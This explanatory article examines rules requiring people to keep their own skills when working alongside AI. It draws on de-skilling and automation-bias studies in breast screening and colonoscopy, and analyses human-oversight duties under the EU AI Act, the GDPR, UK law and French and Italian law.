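# Regulatory requirements for retained human competence alongside AI

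## What does it mean to require people to stay competent alongside AI?

Rules on retained human competence require people who work with automated systems, or their employers, to stay able to check the machine or do its work without it. Aviation authorities and medical regulators wrote such rules long before today's AI, and the European Union's AI Act includes duties about the competence of people who use and oversee AI. The worry behind these rules is de-skilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the task. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

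"Competent" has at least three meanings here, and a rule that secures one of them can leave the others untouched.

### One reader, three competences

Take a radiologist in a breast-screening service who reads mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with software that marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. Her employer has good reason to use it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 for standard reading by two people, and cut the reading workload by 44%, according to a review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*

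The radiologist has AI literacy if she knows what the software is for, where it tends to fail, and that a score of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. The AI Act uses the term for the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. She has oversight competence if she can notice that a particular output is wrong and overrule it. She has unassisted skill if she can read the same images to a stated standard with the software switched off. Retained competence is whatever unassisted skill people still have after AI has taken over some or all of the routine work.

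A hospital manager who completes a course on the software has AI literacy but neither of the other two. The gap is less obvious in doctors, but Qazi and colleagues measured part of it in a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial shows that doctors can complete such a course and still follow bad advice, but it cannot show how much the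 course helped, because everyone had taken it.

People who perform well without AI may still oversee it poorly. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested ten readers from the British breast-screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% alone and 39% with the tool. By contrast, on the 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. The researchers suggested that people may find it easier to dismiss a false mark than to notice a missing one (quoted in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*).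 The study was small, and nearly half its cases contained an AI error, far more than in a clinic.

People who can't read mammograms can oversee software that does, but mainly by monitoring the system as a whole. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases at 12 British sites, they found that the data had shifted and the software's threshold needed resetting. Such a fault appears in the statistics, not in any one image. A quality officer who can't read a mammogram or explain how the software works could still catch it by tracking the weekly share of flagged images, with authority to suspend the software when that share leaves a set range.

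Oversight and reading skill are harder to separate when the task is reading a single image. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* lists nine skills that radiologists need because of AI, such as recording every disagreement with the software and noticing when one has begun to read faster. He points out that none of them is about finding the cancer. But the first is to form one's own reading before opening the AI's, which requires being able to read unaided.

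Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Expertise protects against it, though how well is unclear. In an experiment described in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment with nine readers in which false AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the very experienced readers' share did not change.

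Human overseers can also fail by overruling software that is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, where software acted as the first reader, the human second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 screening observations. In 13 of those, the software had correctly flagged the cancer and the human dismissed it. How often people overrule the software is therefore a poor measure of how well they oversee it.

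### What the competence is for

How much skill a rule should ask for depends on what the human is there to do.

If the purpose is to catch the AI's errors, a reader's average score matters less than her score on the cases the software gets wrong. A reader who is weaker than the software overall can still be useful if she misses different cancers, but the two often miss the same ones. In the double-reading study just described, the software had also missed the remaining 32 of the 45 cancers.

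Taking over when the AI fails requires more. People must be able to handle every kind of case to the full standard and at working speed, and the service needs enough of them. If a screening service cut its reading hours by 44% to match the lower workload in the Swedish figures, switching the software off would leave the remaining staff with about 1.8 times their usual work. It also matters a great deal whether the work can wait. A batch of screening images can sit for a day while someone repairs the software, but a doctor halfway through an examination has to carry on without it.

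The third purpose, training successors, concerns people who do not yet have the skill. It requires experts good enough to teach and to judge a beginner's work, and ordinary cases for the beginner to practise on, which are the cases a service would most like to hand to the machine. It also depends on a forecast of which skills the next generation will use. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, asking which skills clinicians need to retain. In the same article, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to, because the technology came to handle many of those complications. This is one surgeon's recollection and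 not outcome data, but it is a fair warning that a rule can preserve a skill past its usefulness.

### Bainbridge's argument

All three purposes depend on practice, and automation takes practice away. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this problem. It is about operators in process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

Bainbridge argues that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who ends up with two jobs: monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust a control and when, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge also fades. People retrieve it reliably only if they use it often, and they build it up only by acting and seeing the result, so they retain little from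 classroom instruction without practical exercises. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual actions, so they ought to be more skilled than average even though they have had less practice.

Monitoring the computer is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. She also calls monitoring impossible if the firm installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, since it is then unclear by what standard the human should judge the computer's decisions.

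She adds that the problem may stay hidden for a generation. The monitors of her day were former manual operators, "riding on their skills", but later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training. She proposes that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift or, if that isn't possible, train on a simulator, though a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen.

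The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, most of them about controlling physical processes. It does not give a rate at which skills decay, or establish that skill in interpreting images fades in the same way as skill in operating a valve.

### The evidence from colonoscopy

When people speak of de-skilling by AI, they most often have in mind a study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and their work is usually measured by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used data from four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021 and from then on had it on or off according to the date. They compared examinations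 done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a non-randomised before-and-after comparison, and other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than they had managed without it a few months earlier, which complicates the explanation that they had lost skill. Perhaps the patients or the pace of work had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials overstated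 the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors who had already lost skill through exposure to AI, but the data are not enough to decide between these explanations.

Lack of practice is also a doubtful explanation. The doctors still performed 648 examinations without AI in the second period, less than a fifth below the number in the first. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who are used to the software become less motivated, focused and responsible without it. That would be more a change in attention than a loss of skill, and a rule requiring more practice might do little about it.

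*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Between the first and last phases, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 27.2% among experienced doctors and from 31.9% to 36.3% among inexperienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant. The Norwegian and Polish studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and the effect might fade once the software is gone. But some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, the subject of the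 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found that detection without AI held up, although ordinary learning over that time could have masked a decline. For now, de-skilling in this kind of work is a plausible risk of unknown size.

### Four forms of rule

A regulator who wants to guard against that risk can choose from four basic kinds of rule. The examples below apply each one to the mammogram reader.

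| Form of rule | Example | What compliance proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rule | The reader completes a course on the software before using it | She received the instruction | What she can do afterwards |
| Recent-practice rule | She reads a minimum number of mammograms every two years | She is still doing the work | How well she does it, and how much of it the AI does |
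| Performance test | She reads a prepared set of cases and finds a stated share of the cancers | She could do it on those cases on that day | How she reads on an ordinary day, and how long the skill will last |
| Organisational duty | The hospital keeps enough readers available who can work without the software | The hospital is answerable for having them | Whether any particular reader is competent |

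A training rule is easy to enforce and suits AI literacy, which is mostly knowledge. But meeting it is weak evidence of oversight competence, since all 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial would have done so.

Recent-practice rules, which US law applies to mammogram readers, address Bainbridge's concern most directly, provided that they require practice without the software. If cases read with the software on count towards the minimum, a reader can meet it every year without ever working alone. The number of cases read is also a poor measure of quality. The 19 Polish doctors would have met almost any minimum both before and after their detection rate fell.

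A performance test is the only form of requirement that measures the ability itself, but the examiner has to decide which ability to test. Taib and colleagues in effect gave their readers two tests on the same images. With the software off, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the software had failed to mark, and with it on, 39%. A pass mark of 60% would have passed the typical reader without the software and failed her with it. Unassisted skill has to be tested with the AI off, and oversight competence with it on, using cases that include some it gets wrong. A single pass also goes out of date, so some regulators require a recurrent check, a test repeated at fixed intervals as a condition of continuing to work. Sánchez proposes that hospital units using AI periodically audit their unassisted performance, but concedes that nobody yet knows how often to do this or how small a change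 an audit could detect.

An organisational duty suits problems that no individual can solve, such as having enough readers available when the software fails, or watching for drift that shows only in the statistics. It also lets a hospital divide the work, so that some staff keep their unassisted skill while others do not. But a hospital can only show that its readers are competent by citing their courses, caseloads or test results, so the duty is no stronger than the evidence the regulator accepts.

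## What does the EU AI Act require of the people who use and oversee AI?

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers people's competence mainly in three articles. Article 4 concerns AI literacy and applies to everyone who works with any AI system on an organisation's behalf. Article 14 lists what people must be able to do when they oversee a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems are those in categories, such as recruitment, credit or medical devices, that carry the Act's strictest duties. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses such a system, called the deployer, to choose suitable overseers. The provider is the body that develops the system or places it on the market. When a radiologist reads mammograms with AI, the software company is the provider and her hospital is the deployer.

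In July 2026 the EU weakened Article 4. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording, so neither applies yet.

### From "ensure" to "support"

From 2 February 2025, the original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people using AI for them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, replaced this with a duty to take measures "to support the development" of AI literacy. Under the new text, organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

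The old duty also required only effort, but that effort had to be aimed at making sure people knew enough about the AI they used. An inspector could ask whether a nurse knew enough about her tool, and how the hospital could tell. Now the inspector can only ask whether the hospital took suitable steps to help her learn. Under both versions, the organisation must consider people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use, and the people on whom it uses the AI. A hospital that showed the same slides to its radiologists and receptionists might therefore still fall short.

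The final text is a compromise between the EU institutions, which disagreed about who should have the duty at all.

| Version | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Original, from February 2025 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as best they can, a sufficient level of literacy |
| Commission, November 2025 | The Commission and member states | Encourage providers and deployers to take such measures |
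| Council, 13 March 2026 | The Commission and member states | The same, with a reference to the competence duties for high-risk systems |
| Parliament, 26 March 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support the improvement of literacy |
| Final, from 27 July 2026 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to support its development, with no guaranteed level for any individual |

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, would have freed organisations from the duty altogether. The Commission argued that the duty was ineffective because a single rule did not suit every kind of provider and deployer, and that it burdened smaller companies in particular. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that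 the change would save businesses €222.75 million, more than half of the up to €429.5 million a year it expected from all its amendments to the Act. Since organisations still have a duty, the real saving is presumably smaller.

Telecoms associations supported the proposal. Niestadt also records that the EU's data-protection authorities opposed the change to AI literacy, and that the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted organisations to remain responsible for ensuring a sufficient level of it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, sided with the Commission. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it added only a paragraph referring to the Act's training and competence duties for high-risk systems. Parliament wanted organisations to keep a softer duty and adopted its amendments by 569 votes to 45, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of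 harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026 and the member states' ambassadors confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The compromise adopted Parliament's position on who has the duty and included the sentence about not guaranteeing a level of AI literacy. The final Article 4 omits the Council's cross-reference, but this makes little practical difference because the cross-referenced duties bind deployers anyway.

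The European Union gives its reasons for changing the rule in recital 8, one of the numbered explanations at the front of the regulation. They come largely from the Commission and are that strict obligations do not suit every organisation, that they cost smaller companies too much, and that AI literacy should be a strategic priority regardless of legal requirements and penalties. The legislators dropped the Commission's claim that a general duty on organisations was ineffective, which would have been hard to reconcile with a law that keeps such a duty. Recital 8 does not discuss whether staff had become any better at using or checking AI under the old rule.

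### Article 4 in practice

Breaking Article 4 can still lead to penalties, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set them for any infringement of the Act. These may be fines, warnings or other measures. The 2026 regulation also gives the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole authority over certain systems, such as most chatbots whose maker also developed the underlying model. The office can impose fines for breaches of any provision that applies to these systems, including Article 4. But its authority covers deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's corporate group, so a hospital using another company's chatbot answers to its national authority.

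Germany's Bundesnetzagentur has already adapted its guidance, *AI literacy*, to the new text. The guidance confirms that organisations need no standardised training, external certificate or AI officer. It advises them to work out who uses which systems and for what purpose, design measures around those people's training and the risks involved, and record each measure's type, content, length and participants. It also recommends regular evaluation and refresher training where systems or uses change.

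The suggested curriculum starts with the basics and history of AI, moves on to the technical features and risks of the particular system, and ends with training for specific roles. It does not include practice in the underlying task. This is consistent with the Act's definition of AI literacy, which concerns the AI rather than the work it does. A hospital could follow the guidance exactly and keep complete records of what it taught its radiologists, but have no evidence of how well they read mammograms, with or without the software.

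The file still has some legal value. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. Even an organisation with no duty to guarantee a level of literacy may therefore have to explain, after an accident, why the person using the tool did not understand it.

The Commission must still publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and the member states, must still adopt recommendations that include common objectives. These may clarify what "support" means, but they cannot restore a required level for individuals.

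### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". These tasks require very different amounts of skill.

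Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, which includes detecting and dealing with anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. Understanding the limitations is AI literacy applied to one product. It is less clear what skills monitoring requires. In breast screening, a quality officer can do some of it from the statistics, but only someone who can read a mammogram will see that the software has missed a tumour. One missed tumour may not count as an anomaly, though, because software whose instructions give a 90% detection rate is expected to miss one cancer in ten.

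Article 14 requires providers to make it possible for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an AI system's output. A provider could supply much of this knowledge with an on-screen warning. Getting people to resist the bias is much harder, and flawed recommendations still misled the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

The Act also requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available. The radiologist, for example, must know what the software's score means. Interpreting a coloured overlay that marks the suspicious area takes more knowledge, because a person who knows no breast anatomy will learn little from it. Overseers therefore need some knowledge of the field, though much less than they would need to read the image without the software.

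Overseers must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A clerk can sometimes reject an output for good reason by applying a simple rule, for instance that the image comes from a type of scanner for which the provider never tested the software. But reversing an output means putting a different answer in its place, and for that the overseer needs her own view of the case. If she decides not to use the system and the work cannot wait, someone in the organisation must have the skill to do it unaided, even if she does not.

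The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. This takes authority and a little practice. Article 14 does not cover what happens to the patients still waiting when the system stops. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup plans only as part of the technical redundancy that a system may have, and does not require anyone to keep people ready to take over.

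### The two-person check

Article 14(5) adds a stricter safeguard for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The requirement that two people verify each match comes closest to making people do the AI's work. To verify a match, a person has to compare two faces, which is part of what the software has just done. But the person has already seen the software's answer, so the comparison doesn't test what they would have found unaided, and nobody could search a large database by hand. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each result. An authority could use the logs to confirm that two people took part, but not to assess how good they are at matching faces.

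The rule also has a wide exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the check does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### Choosing the overseers

Article 26(2) places an organisational duty on the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The provider can only supply a system that competent people could oversee. The Act defines about seventy terms, including AI literacy, but not "competence", so a deployer has to work out what competence is necessary from the oversight it has to carry out.

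Much of what a deployer must do depends on the provider. The provider's instructions for use must describe the oversight measures, and Article 26(1) requires the deployer to follow those instructions. If they required radiologists to record their own reading before opening the software's, the hospital would have to organise the work that way and would need radiologists able to do it. A requirement to work without the AI could thus become binding even though the Act itself contains none. However, a provider that markets its software as saving time has little reason to include such an instruction.

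Article 9 requires the provider, when reducing the risks of use, to consider the knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer. That expectation could be right when a system goes on sale but wrong ten years later if users have lost skill by relying on it. Articles 14 and 26 do not mention de-skilling, although Article 14 names automation bias. The EU's aviation safety agency addresses de-skilling in its objectives for AI.

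Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows no change to the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. Changes elsewhere in the Act affect their reach in two ways.

A new Article 2(13) concerns high-risk systems that are themselves regulated products or safety components of them, such as medical devices. If the product legislation already gives equivalent protection, the Commission can limit the application of requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 14, provided that the overall level of protection does not fall. This power does not cover Article 26, so a hospital would keep its duty to assign competent overseers even if the Commission relaxed the design rules for the software. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

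The European Union moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly. The Commission must add the Act's design requirements, including human oversight, to the machinery rules by August 2028, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. A factory may therefore end up with a machine designed for competent oversight but, unless another law requires it, no duty to put a competent person in charge of it.

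### Must an overseer be able to do the task?

"Necessary competence" can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, overseers need to understand only what the tool is for, where it fails and how to stop it. On the broad reading, oversight is effective only if overseers can judge outputs independently, so they need a good part of the skill that the software replaces. No court has had to choose between these readings, because the duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

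The narrow reading has a fair amount of support. Most of the list in Article 14(4) is about the system and how it behaves. Recital 91 of the original Act describes the competence of overseers as including, in particular, an adequate level of AI literacy. When the European Commission explained in 2025 what would remain after its changes to Article 4, it referred to "training obligations" for deployers of high-risk systems. There is also a practical argument for the narrow reading, since some systems do things no person can, such as finding patterns in thousands of sensor readings at once. If every overseer had to be able to do the task, nobody could lawfully oversee those systems.

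Supporters of the broad reading can cite the purpose of oversight, which under Article 14(2) is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that remain despite the Act's other safeguards. A system that has passed its accuracy tests will still make mistakes in individual cases, and a person can prevent the resulting harm only by recognising the mistake. The power to reverse an output also supports this reading. Article 26(2) supports it too, because it lists competence and training separately, and the word "competence" would add nothing if a course were enough. Recital 91 helps the narrow reading less than it first appears to, since "in particular" makes AI literacy only one part of competence.

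Even after the 2026 change to Article 4, Article 26(2) still requires overseers to have the necessary competence, whatever measures the deployer took to develop it. The new sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy refers only to "this obligation", meaning the one in Article 4. A hospital need not guarantee that any particular employee understands AI, but it may not assign someone who lacks the necessary understanding to oversee a high-risk system.

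On balance, the competence required depends on the oversight measure, so the text doesn't support either reading for every system. The narrow reading is enough for a quality officer who tracks the weekly share of flagged mammograms. The broad reading is much more convincing if the measure is case-by-case review with the power to reverse the result, because a reviewer who can't tell a good output from a bad one can't minimise any risk. For example, a recruiter who reviews the applications that a ranking tool has rejected has to be able to judge them against the job to spot any that were wrongly rejected.

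The broad reading supports a requirement to judge outputs while the AI is on, but it does not easily cover unassisted skill. A hospital also could not satisfy it merely by pointing to its radiologists' experience, because using the tool made even the experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study worse at finding the cancers it had missed.

Neither article sets a test, a pass mark, a minimum caseload or an interval for rechecking overseers, and neither requires people to practise or prove their skills with the AI switched off. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so a deployer that learned someone had lost it would have to retrain or replace that person. But deployers have no express duty to check whether anyone has lost it. Article 26(5) requires them to monitor the operation of the system, but not the people overseeing it.

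A deployer will therefore have to rely mostly on evidence created for other purposes, such as professional licences, job histories and course records. Article 26(3) leaves other legal duties in place, including those under professional regulation and data-protection law on automated decisions. For now, these duties may do more than the AI Act to determine how skilled an overseer has to be. The Act also assumes that skilled people can oversee AI reliably, which is disputed.

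### Dates, standards and guidance

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The European Union has postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which will normally include mammography software because it is a medical device.

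Many systems will remain exempt from these duties for longer. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this to new copies of the same model. A private clinic could install an existing mammography product in 2029 and, as long as the design stayed the same, have no duty under Article 26(2) to assign competent overseers. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The effect of the exemption for existing systems will depend on how often providers update their software and which updates count as significant.

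The EU postponed the dates largely because the technical standards were late. The most relevant here is prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, so following a draft does not give them this protection. Even a finished standard on Article 14 might not cover staff in much detail, because that article governs the design of the system and the measures that the provider identifies.

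The European Commission's guidelines may be more useful to deployers. The 2026 regulation requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, which cover the design of oversight and the choice of overseers. In November 2025, the Commission listed guidance on the obligations of providers and deployers as under preparation. The 2026 regulation sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product legislation, but for the oversight guidelines, recital 40 requires only that supporting measures be ready "in due time". The oversight guidelines could settle whether necessary competence includes skill at the task. They would have some influence, because Article 99(1) requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account in their rules on penalties.

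## What do other laws on automated decisions require of the human reviewer?

The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply before December 2027, but several other laws already govern the people who review automated decisions. They differ in what the reviewer must be competent at and what happens if she isn't.

### Authority and competence under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

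Article 22 does not mention the reviewer's skill. The reference to competence comes from guidelines that a group of national data-protection authorities adopted in 2017 and their successor body endorsed in 2018, according to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026). Under the guidelines, human involvement takes a decision out of Article 22 only if it is more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), repeats this passage and adds that the human's part needs a certain degree of relevance and capacity.

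"Competence" is better read here as ability than as legal power, although it often means legal power in European law. "Authority" already covers power, and the guidelines use the phrase "authority and capability" for reviews that people request after an automated decision. A loan officer therefore needs more than her bank's permission to overrule the software. To change a decision for good reason, she has to recognise that a score is wrong for this applicant, which is oversight competence. She can look at the score throughout, so the guidelines do not require her to be able to assess an application without it.

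If a bank's reviewer lacks this ability, her review doesn't count. The bank's decisions remain solely automated, and Article 22 allows them only under one of its three exceptions. A competent reviewer would free the bank from Article 22, so the bank has a reason to claim that it has one. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe using a nominal human to make a system look safe. The paper overstates the legal effect when it suggests that human involvement removes all GDPR protection, because the rest of the regulation still applies. But the applicant does lose the specific right to human intervention, and may get a reviewer who adds nothing in return. The paper also cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks.

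The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau can't escape Article 22 just because someone at the bank signs the refusal. But the test is how far the lender relies on the score, not how well its staff could judge an application.

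In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, France's data-protection authority. This is the largest fine so far under Article 22, but it also left the competence question open, because the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all and so had no reviewer whose competence it could assess.

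A July 2025 version of the Dutch data protection authority's guidance requires reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In an earlier consultation draft, covered in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the authority insisted that responsibility should not lie with the reviewer alone. It listed training, testing and monitoring among the organisation's tasks, which makes the organisation responsible for the reviewer's competence.

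Article 22 remains unchanged for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in a Digital Omnibus on data rules, separate from the one that amended the AI Act. The first compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights network. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Parliament still had no position on 25 October, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026).

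### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026. They allow most significant automated decisions if the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

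The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful" or mention competence. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister may specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement. The Act requires less of the intelligence services, whose decisions are not entirely automated as long as a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

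The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fills some of the gap in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It expects reviewers to assess the decision while they can still affect it, to have the power to change it, and to take account of the relevant data. They should also be "suitably trained and qualified to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations, and risks". This last requirement is mostly AI literacy. A loan officer could meet it by understanding how the scoring model works, even if she had never decided an application herself.

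The ICO is stricter about procedure. A human must review every decision before it takes effect, so occasional spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what the human did. In one of the draft's examples, a manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement without asking how well the manager can spot errors in the data. A reviewer who followed the procedure but agreed with every faulty record would be hard to distinguish from a good one.

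Inadequate human review has lighter consequences in the UK than in the EU. A British bank would have to treat its decisions as automated and offer the safeguards, whereas an EU bank without one of the three exceptions would have to stop making decisions this way. Some British bodies have set themselves a higher standard. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for local government written with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for human review to be "timely, meaningful, and competent".

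In May 2026, ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) noted evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The regulator's guidance may change before it becomes final, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 13 November. The regulator is also preparing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

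### Mastery in France and support work in Italy

France has restricted automated decisions since 1978, when it barred courts from basing judgments about a person's behaviour solely on automated processing. In 2018 it allowed public authorities to make more administrative decisions by algorithm alone, and the Constitutional Council upheld this, with conditions, in decision 2018-765 DC. One condition is that the data controller, in practice the authority, must ensure its mastery (*maîtrise*) of the algorithm and any changes to it. The controller must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form they can understand, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's checking and approval. The duty of mastery is now in Article 47 of the French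 data-protection act.

This standard is demanding, but it applies to the algorithm. A tax office could explain every step of its algorithm even if none of its staff could still work out a complicated assessment by hand. The ruling comes closer to requiring unassisted skill when it says that an authority must decide a person's appeal without relying exclusively on the algorithm. Someone at the authority must therefore be able to form a view of the case. However, that official may still start from the algorithm's answer, and the ruling sets no standard for how well the official must assess the case.

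Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, restricts how AI may be used but sets no competence requirements for the people who use it. Article 13 limits AI in the intellectual professions, such as law and engineering, to instrumental and support activities, and the professional's own intellectual work must prevail. Professionals must also tell clients in plain language which AI systems they use. In public administration, Article 14 restricts AI to a supporting role and leaves the official solely responsible for the decision. It also requires public bodies to adopt training measures for the people who use AI.

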